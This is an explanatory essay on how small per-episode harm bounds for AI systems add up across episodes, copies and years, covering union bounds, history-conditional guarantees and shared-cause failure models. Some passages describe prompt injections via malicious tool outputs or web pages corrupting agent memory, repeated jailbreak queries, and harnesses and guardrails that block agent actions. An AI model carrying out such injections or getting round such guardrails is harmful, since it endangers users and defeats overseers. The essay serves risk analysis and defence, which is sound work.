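# How small per-episode harm bounds add up across many deployments, copies and years

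## What a per-episode harm bound promises

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system causes harm, derived from an explicit mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification, and some AI researchers want similar standards for powerful AI. A bound often covers a small unit of operation, such as one decision or one task, but the public is exposed to the combined risk from everything that all copies of the system do for as long as they run.

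Guaranteed safe AI is one proposal for producing such bounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, inside the world model, and issues a quantitative guarantee that outsiders can audit. In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

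The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification. More often it will probably be a probabilistic certificate, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. "Sound" means that the true probability is no higher than the bound. Both kinds of guarantee are relative to the world model, so "at most one in a million" means at most one in a million if the world behaves as the model describes. If the modellers cannot assign probabilities to something, such as human behaviour, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to check the specification for every one of them.

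The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this direction since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would fund a general mathematical toolkit instead of specialised AI systems to use it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Its example specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. Such a bound covers only the risk that the system adds.

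### Units of exposure

An action is a single step by which a system can affect the world, such as sending a message or moving a control surface. An episode is one bounded run of actions, such as a task, a conversation or a flight. A copy is one running instance of a model, and copies of the same model share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The fleet is all the copies in operation. Exposure is the total number of actions, episodes or hours over which harm could occur.

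We can't tell how much total risk a bound allows without knowing its unit. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per episode, each copy runs 10,000 episodes a year, and the fleet has 1,000 copies. The table gives the highest expected number of harms that a bound of one in a million allows, depending on the unit.

| Unit of the bound | In one episode | One copy, one year | Whole fleet, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
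| Per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Per episode | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Per copy and year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Three developers could advertise the same figure even though the harm their certificates allow across their fleets differs by a factor of a million. A bound can be converted upwards by multiplying, but not downwards by dividing, because a single risky episode, such as an annual database migration, may carry all of the year's risk. A yearly bound therefore only limits each episode in that year to the same figure, which is why the last row starts with one in a million and not with something 10,000 times smaller.

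Public limits are likely to be set in the larger units. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could mandate a maximum yearly frequency for adverse events of each magnitude, which engineers call a societal risk curve. Comparing a per-action certificate with such a curve requires the number of actions per episode, episodes per copy, and copies. Those numbers depend on the deployment and may grow after the verifier has finished. They can be very large. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of a billion users held one conversation a day, a bound of one in a million per conversation would allow up to 1,000 expected harms daily.

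The difference between per-action and per-episode risk also shows up in experiments. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested guardrails that reject any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The test problem was a ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high, ending the episode. Episodes last at most 25 actions. One guardrail used the true probabilities of harm. It brought explosions close to zero with a low enough threshold, but explosions were common with a threshold of 0.1 per action, because the risk accumulates over an episode. If every action carried a 0.1 chance of harm, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

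*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-unit mismatch" for a related problem, in which a harmful action makes up a smaller share of the actions in a longer episode. An agent that reads a private file, does 18 harmless things and then emails the file to an outsider has committed one harmful action in 20. A gate that only keeps the share of harmful actions at or below 5% can let this through every time. Yu and colleagues replayed 984 logged episodes from each of two small language models in AgentDojo, a test environment in which tool outputs may contain malicious instructions. A gate tuned to the harm rate per action kept that rate within its budget, but the share of episodes with harm went over the budget. In three of the four settings compared, harm occurred in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes, as often as with no gate.

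### Three different totals

Even with the unit settled, "total risk" can mean the probability of at least one harm over the whole exposure (the any-harm probability), the expected number of harms, or the probability of many harms at once.

If 100 copies each run one episode with a 1% chance of harm, the expected number of harms is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether or not their failures are correlated. If the copies fail independently, the probability of any harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, and the probability of ten or more harms is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that the copies share a flaw, so that either all 100 cause harm, with probability 1%, or none does. The probability of any harm then falls to 1%, but the probability of ten or more harms rises to 1%.

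For limited harms that recur, such as wrong refunds or lost files, the expected number of harms is usually the most useful measure, because the losses add up and an operator can compensate for them. The two fleets are equal on this measure. For a single irreversible catastrophe, the relevant measure is the probability of any harm, since there is no later period over which to average and a second catastrophe may add little to the first. The fleet with the shared flaw is much safer on this measure, although it is much worse if society can absorb scattered failures but not simultaneous ones.

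People in finance have long worried about that last case. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that a fleet of agents built on one foundation model breaks the premise that distress at one institution is mostly specific to it and that the rest of the system can therefore absorb it. In their model, the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) stays above a floor however large the fleet grows. They treat irreversible harm separately, arguing that if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, neither detection nor repair can substitute for prevention. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the work supports the distinction between average and extreme losses but does not establish how large the extreme losses would be.

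### Bounds that depend on what has already happened

A marginal bound limits the probability of harm in an episode, averaged over everything that may have happened before it. A history-conditional bound is stronger because it limits the probability of harm in the next episode whatever has happened so far.

Suppose an agent keeps a memory between episodes. In its first episode, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a malicious web page corrupts the memory, without causing harm in that episode. Every later episode ends in harm if the memory is corrupted, and none does if it is clean. A marginal bound of one in 1,000 is therefore correct for each later episode. Yet once one harm has occurred, the next episode is certain to end in harm too. The marginal bound is enough to compute the expected number of harms, but it doesn't help an operator who has just seen an incident decide whether to keep the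 agent running.

Yu and colleagues' own guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over both the choice of past episodes and the new episode. Their method, conformal risk control, uses past episodes to set a stopping threshold that keeps the average loss on a new episode within a set limit. They note that individual batches can exceed that limit. The method also assumes that old and new episodes are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. The agent with the corrupted memory would violate this assumption. Bengio and colleagues instead bound the probability of harm from an action given the full sequence of observations so far.

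*CENTRY* (2026), a model for the continual monitoring of AI risk, gives an intermediate guarantee. Given the history up to the present, three components of risk all stay below their limits throughout the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee does not condition on what happens during those steps, so if something goes wrong at step two, the probability of exceeding a limit in the remaining steps may be much higher than δ.

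The difference matters for reading test results, because testers often start each attempt from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) contrasts such evidence with the risk from a campaign of many attempts at a dangerous task. The task has k milestones, each with probability p of success per attempt, and the agent gets B attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the probability of completing the task is approximately Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the probability is approximately (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With three milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives one in 10 million and the second about one in 6,000. Multiplying the single-attempt figure by 100 gives the first answer, which understates the risk by a factor of more than 1,600 if the agent saves its progress.

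### The bound and the confidence in it

Many certificates contain a second probability, the probability that the harm bound itself holds. In the result of Bengio and colleagues, this is at least 1 − δ. Their method keeps a set of theories about the world that remain plausible given the data, and uses the highest probability of harm under any of them as the bound. The bound is valid as long as the true theory is in the set. Keeping more theories makes it less likely that the true one is left out, but it also makes the bound more pessimistic, so more harmless actions are blocked.

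In this result, δ covers all time steps at once, so it is added to the total once, while the per-action harm bound is added once for every action. With δ = 1%, a harm bound of one in a billion per action, and a million actions, the probability of any harm is at most 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%. Making the per-action bound a thousand times tighter would lower that total only to about 1%.

Doubt about the world model can also add up over steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a policy proven to meet its specification over n steps, using a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. We should then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that the policy meets the specification in the real world. For ε of one in a million and a million steps, this bound is only about 37%, even though the policy is proven never to fail in the model.

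*agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to AI agents, sets a limit q* on the probability of harm per episode and a ceiling α on the chance that the procedure certifies an agent above that limit. In statistical testing, such a ceiling describes the test. The chance that a certified agent is unsafe also depends on what share of the agents tested are unsafe, so an α of 5% does not mean that a certified agent has a 5% chance of being unsafe.

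### Parfit on ignoring small chances

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984, section 27) rejects the view that chances below some threshold, such as one in a million, have no moral significance. Section 28 lists this view as the third of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Parfit instead multiplies the small chance by the number of people affected. A vote in a large marginal state may have a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but the outcome affects 200 million people, so the vote's expected benefit is twice the average benefit per person.

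Parfit's passage on nuclear reactors is the closest to AI certificates. Parfit supposes that engineers ignore all chances at or below one in a million, and that each of a reactor's many components has exactly this chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many reactors, it would not take many days to run this risk a million times, and "There would fairly soon be a catastrophe." Parfit gives no numbers of reactors or components, but with 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, the risk would be run a million times in ten days, and the expected number of catastrophes in that time would be one.

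One step of Parfit's argument does not carry over directly, because he stipulates the actual chance of failure, whereas a certificate gives only an upper bound. The true probability may be far lower, so a large total shows that the certificate does not rule out a catastrophe, without showing that one will happen.

Some decision theorists reject Parfit's conclusion and say agents should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. Barrington credits it with solving several stubborn problems, including how absolute moral prohibitions can guide anyone when every act has some small chance of breaking them. But anyone who adopts a cut-off must still decide what to apply it to. A cut-off of one in a million excludes the risk from each component on each day, but not the combined risk from all the reactors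 over ten days.

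## Adding up the bounds, with and without independence

Adding the per-episode bounds gives an upper bound on the chance of harm anywhere in the fleet, whether or not the episodes are independent. Multiplying the chances that each episode ends well is correct if the episodes are independent, but episodes of AI systems often aren't, because copies share weights and may also share tools, memory and users.

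### The union bound

Suppose N episodes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N of causing harm. The probability that at least one of them causes harm is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. This rule is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality.

The bound follows from sorting the possible futures that contain any harm by the episode in which the first harm occurs. Each such future falls into exactly one group, so the probability of any harm is the sum of the groups' probabilities. The group for episode i contains only futures in which episode i causes harm, so its probability is at most pᵢ. The probability of any harm is therefore at most the sum of the pᵢ, which is Np if all N episodes have the same bound p.

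This argument makes no assumption about how one episode affects another. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives an example with strong dependence. An algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits by slightly changing its previous guess, so consecutive guesses differ in only one bit on average. Until the algorithm finds the string, each guess viewed on its own is uniformly random, so it is very unlikely to be close to the target. The chance that any of the guesses comes close is at most that small probability times the number of guesses, even though the guesses are heavily correlated. An agent's consecutive actions are similarly correlated because each one starts from the situation the previous one left.

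The bound also follows from the expected number of harms. Expectations add whether or not the episodes are independent, so the expected number is exactly p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. The number of harms is at least 1 whenever any harm occurs, so the probability of at least one harm cannot exceed this sum. If the sum is larger than 1, it is still meaningful as an expected count.

The sum may exceed the true any-harm probability because it counts a future with three harms three times. By the second Bonferroni inequality, the excess is at most the sum, over all pairs of episodes, of the probability that both cause harm. If no two harms can occur together, the union bound is exact.

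### The range that marginal bounds leave open

Suppose we know the exact marginal probability of harm in each episode, but not how the episodes depend on each other. The probability of any harm across the episodes is then at least the largest single-episode probability, because harm in the riskiest episode is enough. It is at most the sum of the single-episode probabilities, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

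These limits are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and nobody can tighten them without more information. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) shows this by constructing cases that reach the limits. We can represent all possible futures as a line of length 1, on which the futures with harm in episode i have total length pᵢ.

- If we lay these stretches end to end, they cover a length equal to the sum. In this case the harms exclude one another, so at most one of them can occur.
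- If we place every stretch inside the longest one, they cover only the length of the longest. In this case no episode causes harm unless the riskiest one does too, as can happen when a single flaw affects them all.

If the lengths add up to more than 1, the stretches have to overlap, but they can still cover the whole line, in which case harm is certain. For a million episodes that each have a risk of exactly one in a million, the probability of at least one harm could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%. A certificate gives only upper limits on the individual probabilities, which may all be zero, so it establishes only the upper end of that range.

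Salako's main theorem extends this to the probability of at least k harms. When all N episodes have the same probability p, the highest possible value is Np/k, or 1 if that is smaller. For the earlier fleet of 100 copies with a 1% risk each, the probability of ten or more harms is therefore at most 10%. It reaches 10% if the copies fall into ten groups of ten and each group fails as a unit with probability 1%, never at the same time as another group. A flaw shared by all 100 copies is not the worst case, because it gives a probability of only 1%.

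When the probabilities are unequal, the limit on the probability of k or more harms can be far below the expected number of harms divided by k. Suppose an agent runs two routine episodes with a 0.1% risk each and one database migration with a 10% risk. The expected number of harms is 0.102, and dividing by k = 2 gives 5.1%. But there is only one migration, so two or more harms must include at least one from a routine episode, and the probability of that is at most 0.2%.

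### Independent episodes

If the episodes are independent and each has probability p of harm, the probability that all N are harmless is (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one causes harm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For small p, this is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p.

The approximation is always slightly too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety limit. Inequalities in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* imply that the error is smaller than p for any p up to two thirds, so it is harmless in practice. The same work shows that independence changes the answer little when the sum of the individual probabilities, S, is small. Under independence, the probability of any harm lies between S − S²/2 and S. For a sum of 1%, that is between 0.995% and 1%.

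A developer who wants to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely therefore gains almost nothing by assuming independence. The assumption makes a noticeable difference only once the sum of the bounds is a sizeable fraction of 1, and by then the total risk is already large.

### The same formula without independence

The expression 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is also a valid upper limit for dependent episodes, provided that the bound on each episode is history-conditional. The proof uses the chain rule of probability:

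P(no harm in N episodes) = P(1st harmless) × P(2nd harmless, given that the 1st was) × … × P(Nth harmless, given that all earlier ones were)

This equation holds for any kind of dependence. If the risk in the next episode is at most p whatever has happened so far, every factor on the right is at least 1 − p. The product is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the any-harm probability is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Independence would mean that earlier episodes don't affect the risk, but the proof only requires that the risk never rises above p.

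A marginal bound is not enough. Suppose an attacker picks one of a million episodes at random and plants an instruction in it that always causes harm. Before any episode runs, each has a one-in-a-million risk, so a marginal bound of one in a million is correct. But harm is certain, whereas the formula gives a 63% chance. A history-conditional bound of one in a million would be false, because once half the episodes have passed without harm, the risk in the next one is one in 500,000. If the first 999,999 are harmless, the last is certain to cause harm.

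With only marginal bounds, Np is the only safe combined bound. The guarantee of Yu and colleagues therefore supports only the sum, while the per-action bound of Bengio and colleagues supports the tighter formula whenever it is valid.

The proof conditions only on histories without harm, so we can limit the any-harm probability by limiting the hazard rate, which is the risk in the next episode given no harm so far. That is not enough to limit the number of harms. In the earlier example, an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of a corrupted memory. If its second episode is harmless, the memory must be clean and the hazard rate drops to zero, so the any-harm probability stays at one in 1,000 however long the agent runs. But if harm occurs once, it occurs in every later episode.

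A bound that also holds after earlier harms rules out such runs of failures. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* proves that, under such a bound, N episodes are no more likely to produce at least a given number of harms than N independent trials with probability p. The proof replaces the real episodes with independent trials one at a time, beginning with the last, and no replacement lowers the chance of reaching that number. For 100 episodes at 1%, the probability of ten or more harms is then below one in ten million, whereas marginal bounds allow it to be as high as 10%.

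The chain rule also applies to episodes that run simultaneously in different copies. We can list the copies in any order, but the bound for each copy must hold given the outcomes of all the copies before it on the list. A certificate based only on a copy's own history does not establish this. If 50 other copies have just caused harm, the next one may well have the same flaw, and such common causes can push its risk far above p.

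### A one-in-a-million bound over many episodes

The table applies both limits to a per-episode bound of one in a million. The second column is the sum of the bounds, which is also the highest possible expected number of harms. The last column is the exact probability of at least one harm if the episodes are independent and each has a risk of exactly one in a million.

| Episodes | Sum of the bounds = expected number of harms | Any-harm limit from marginal bounds | Any-harm limit from history-conditional bounds |
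|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.09995% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 9.52% |
| 1 million | 1 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 100% | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 100 | 100% | over 99.999% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100% | over 99.999% |

The two limits are almost identical up to 10,000 episodes and still close at 100,000. At one million, the sum reaches 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, the union bound excludes nothing from this point on.

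If a million independent episodes each have a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the expected number of harms is 1, but the chance of any harm is about 63%. There is about a 37% chance of no harm, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The cases with several harms bring the average up to 1. The chance of any harm passes 50% at about 693,000 episodes.

The history-conditional limit is not much help either from ten million episodes onwards, because it is so close to 100%. The expected number of harms still distinguishes a fleet that may cause ten from one that may cause 1,000. If a harm must never happen, the certificate cannot rule it out with useful confidence at one million episodes or more, so a tighter bound or less exposure is necessary.

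### Where independence enters unannounced

Few people would claim outright that all copies of a model fail independently. More often, people assume it implicitly by using a calculation that depends on it.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a probability of harm of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 0.1, ten times higher than with a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

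If we know only each safeguard's failure probability, the chance that they all fail can be as high as the smallest of those probabilities. We can multiply the probabilities if each one is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. For two safeguards, that means measuring how often the second misses cases that the first has missed. This rate may be much higher than the second safeguard's failure rate on ordinary cases, because cases that get past one safeguard tend to be difficult.

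Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use conditional factors of this kind for AI agents. The first layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the applicable policies. The second checks that the agent has a certificate for the environment it is in, and the third enforces physical limits during execution. Here all three layers have to hold, so a failure in any one makes the system unsafe.

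If each of three layers holds with probability 99%, the union bound guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 97%, whatever the dependence between them. The chain rule gives the exact figure by multiplying the probability that the first layer holds, the probability that the second holds given the first, and the probability that the third holds given both. If good plans make the later layers more reliable, so that each holds with a conditional probability of 99.5%, the result is about 98%.

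If safeguards tend to fail together, assuming independence can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the design. It overstates the risk when all layers have to hold, as Bensalem and colleagues point out for layers that share one language model. When the safeguards are backups for each other, it understates the risk, potentially by many orders of magnitude.

Testers also assume independence when they count repeated trials as separate evidence. Suppose they run ten scenarios 100 times each and see no harm. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 1,000 runs provide little more evidence than ten would. The steps within an agent's run are not independent trials either, because each step depends on the context that earlier steps created. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that standard statistical learning guarantees do not apply directly to records of such runs. Some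 statistical methods tolerate dependence within a sequence, but the researchers know of none that also handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and failures from a shared model.

An average over typical users hides the risk from users who look for failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a given bad behaviour. They find that many queries, including attempted jailbreaks that the model usually refuses, have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. An evaluation can easily miss those few, because it typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

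Suppose one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and all others have zero. The average is one in a million, and 500 typical queries have a total risk of about 0.05%. A user who finds one of the bad queries and submits it 500 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The average is correct for typical traffic, but this user's queries aren't a random sample of it. A bound that covers such users has to hold for every query they might choose, including those they choose after seeing earlier answers.

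Even without such users, averaging the probabilities causes a smaller error. Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk of a set of queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), where each query has its own probability. Using the average probability in 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ instead gives a figure that is too low whenever the individual probabilities differ. For two independent queries at 20% and 0%, the true risk is 20%, but the average of 10% gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The sum of the probabilities avoids this error because it always equals N times their average.

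### The union bound in AI Harness

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) applies the union bound to a certification scheme for AI agents. A harness is the software layer between a model and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as a tool call, and the harness accepts, changes, delays or blocks it. The scheme identifies a set of states from which the harness can always keep the system within acceptable limits. The proof is worst-case and covers every proposal and every disturbance that the model of the system includes.

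Those assumptions may fail because the model makes a proposal outside the range that the proof covers, a sensor reading is wrong, or the environment behaves in an unforeseen way. Zhong and Zhu assume that, given the history so far, the probability of any such failure at step t is at most εₜ. The probability that the system leaves the acceptable states within H steps is then at most the sum of the εₜ over those steps, whether or not the failures are independent.

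They place several limits on this result:

- Once the sum exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous.
- It applies only to a finite number of steps, and a constant non-zero risk per step gives no guarantee for an unlimited run.
- Each εₜ needs an outside justification, and a failure frequency from one finite experiment does not provide it.
- A type of failure that the modellers left out has no known probability, so the sum does not cover it. Zhong and Zhu class this as an error in the specification.

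The assumption that each εₜ holds given the history is stronger than the union bound requires. With the chain rule, it would justify the tighter limit 1 − (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)…(1 − ε_{H−1}). For a million steps with a risk of one in a million each, this limit is about 63%, while the union bound gives a vacuous 100%.

History also matters for the worst-case proof, because a model may propose different actions in the same external state depending on what came before. A certifier that ignores the history and prepares for every proposal that could occur in that state must guard against combinations that would never arise. In one small example with two possible histories and two possible proposals, such a certifier cannot certify any state, although safe operation is possible from both acceptable states if the history matches.

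Zhong and Zhu ran 450 episodes with the full harness, and such an assumption failed in 22 of them (4.9%), where the model made proposals outside the range that the proof covered. In the other 428 episodes, the harness recorded no violations and completed every task. If 4.9% were a justified bound per episode, the sum of the bounds would pass 1 after 21 episodes. Harm could still be unlikely by then, because the system may stay within its limits even when a failed assumption removes the proof's protection.

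## How shared causes change the total

Copies of an AI model share their weights, so any flaw in one is present in all of them. Reliability engineers have faced the same problem with identical sensors, valves and control computers since the 1970s. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries.

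The model splits each copy's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which make every copy in the group fail together. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect each copy independently. If β is 0.1 and a copy fails, there is a 10% chance that the whole group failed with it.

### A million copies with a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a million copies each run one episode, and each has a one-in-a-million risk of causing harm. We can calculate the three totals for any β.

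The expected number of harms is 1 for any value of β. Separate causes contribute 1 − β harms on average. A common cause contributes the other β, because it occurs with probability β × 10⁻⁶ and then produces a million harms.

The fleet causes no harm only if the common cause does not occur and no copy fails from a separate cause of its own. The probability of any harm is therefore 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)ᴺ, where N is the number of copies. It falls as β rises because more of the failures happen together.

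The probability that all copies fail together is almost exactly β × 10⁻⁶. If the copies failed independently, it would be one in 10 to the power of six million.

| β | Expected number of harms | Probability of any harm | Probability that all copies fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63.2% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1 | 59.3% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39.3% | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.5% | 1 in 1.1 million |
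| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million |

The probability of any harm falls slowly at first as β, the fraction of failures that are shared, rises. It is still 39% when half of all failures are shared, and reaches 1% only when β is about 0.99. A developer who argues that a fleet is safer than the union bound suggests, because its copies tend to fail together, would have to show that they almost never fail separately.

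The last column matters for anyone who wants to estimate β from incident records. If the fleet runs its million episodes every day and β is 0.1, the operator will see about 0.9 scattered harms a day. The remaining 0.1 expected harms per day come from an event that happens about once in 27,000 years and causes a million harms. Until that event happens, the incident record will look complete and its average will look stable, although both leave out a tenth of the expected harm.

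### Estimates of β

For hardware, engineers usually take β from checklists or expert judgement. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. For digital equipment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) cites a Norwegian oil and gas handbook that gives 3% for hardwired safety systems, 5% for programmable ones and 7% for standard industrial controllers.

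Identical software may have a much higher β, because any design fault in a program is present in every copy from the start, whereas copies of a pump wear out at different times. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) studied the system that automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor. It has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, which use sensor readings to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. For failures that strike all eight, they estimated β at 0.045 for the hardware and 0.43 for the software.

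The two processors in a division also share sensor readings that the other divisions do not receive. Shorthill and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own β, which was 0.57 for software. With both shares counted, only 0.3% of software failures affect a single processor alone.

These numbers come from a scoring table, not from failure records, which hardly exist for such systems. An analyst grades eight features, including the diversity of the software, the similarity of the inputs, testing and safety culture, and adds up the weights. Shorthill and colleagues raised the highest possible β from 0.3 to 0.999 because they expected identical software to fail together. One of their results suggests the table can still be too optimistic. The processors that count the votes for a shutdown run the same software on the same inputs, yet by the table's scores, 43% of their software failures affect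 only one processor at a time. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) write in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical software with identical inputs offers no protection, which would put β close to 1. These values don't carry over to AI models, so researchers have to measure the correlation for those models directly.

The division into pairs also exposes a weakness of the basic model, which covers only failures of single units and failures of all units at once. An AI fleet will have many smaller groups, such as all copies that read from one customer's database. Suppose a million copies form 1,000 groups of 1,000, and that 10% of each copy's risk comes from causes that affect the whole fleet, 50% from causes that affect its group and 40% from causes that affect it alone. The probability of any harm is then 33%. The probability of at least 1,000 harms is about one in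 2,000, because any of the 1,000 groups could have a group-wide failure. If we ignored the groups and kept only the fleet-wide 10%, we would estimate the probability of at least 1,000 harms at one in 10 million.

### Redundant safeguards

A high β lowers the probability of any harm in a fleet where each copy can cause harm alone, but raises it where safeguards back each other up.

If two safeguards each miss one dangerous case in 1,000 and fail independently, they both miss one case in a million. If β, the share of each safeguard's misses that come from a common cause, is 0.1, the common cause alone makes both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Independent misses add (0.9 × 0.001)², which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in 9,900, about a hundred times the rate under independence.

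Adding a third safeguard of the same kind barely helps, because it makes independent misses even rarer but the common cause still defeats all three. The total stays at one in 10,000. Compared with a single safeguard, any number of them can reduce the chance of failure by at most a factor of 1/β. That is a factor of ten when β is 0.1, and little more than two with the 0.43 that Shorthill and colleagues estimated for software. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1. With a β of 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 1%, compared with one in ten billion if they failed independently.

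Rausand and Lundteigen show the same effect for equipment that operators test at regular intervals. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and τ the time between tests. For two identical units of which one is enough, the average probability that the system is out of action is approximately

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

For three units of which two must work, the first term is three times as large as for the pair, and the second is unchanged. If λτ is 0.01 and β is 0.05, the first term is 0.003% for the pair and 0.009% for the three units. The second is 0.025% in both cases, so the choice of design matters less than a modest change in β. The NRC reports a similar result for a digital system that starts safety injection in a reactor. The system's unavailability rises nearly in proportion to β, from 1.7 in a million for a β of 0.01 to 19 in a million for 0.1 and 42 in a million for 0.2. The analysts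 had to assume these values of β because they lacked data on common-cause failures in such systems.

Ashmore and colleagues describe two cases in which a backup failed for the same reason as the system it was meant to replace. The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. The same numeric overflow shut down the backup and, moments later, the active system, and the rocket was lost. In British air traffic control, a latent fault shut down the main flight server and then the standby server, which ran identical software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

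Using different software for each safeguard lowers β but does not bring it to zero. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. All the programs passed acceptance tests, but heavier testing found more shared faults than independent mistakes would have produced. Separate programs also offer no protection if the requirements are wrong. The same is true of two AI safeguards built by different teams but verified against the same faulty specification.

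### The Boeing 787's generator control units

In April 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety directive for all Boeing 787 airplanes. Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. According to the directive (Federal Register, 2015), each airplane has four main control units, associated with the engine-mounted generators. If all four started at the same time and stayed on, they would shut down together after 248 days, whatever the phase of flight. The airplane would then lose all alternating current, which could lead to a loss of control.

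The directive does not specify the counter's format. A common type of 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second would overflow after 248.55 days, which is consistent with the directive.

If an airplane's four units are powered up at the same time and not reset afterward, they are certain to fail in the same hour. An analyst who treated them as independent would have calculated a far lower chance. Suppose each unit fails in one random hour out of the 5,952 in 248 days. Each of the other three units would then have a one-in-5,952 chance of failing in the same hour as the first, so the chance of all four failing together would be about one in 211 billion.

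The units failed together because they shared both a flaw and a trigger, the simultaneous power-up. If staff had started them on different days, each would still have failed after 248 days, but one at a time. According to Shorthill and colleagues, software failures in general require a hidden defect and operating conditions that activate it, and several copies fail together when those conditions coincide. The 787 fleet was less exposed to simultaneous failure than a single airplane, since different airplanes had different power-up times. Copies of an AI agent may be more exposed than the fleet was if they all start at a new release or all react to the same date or news.

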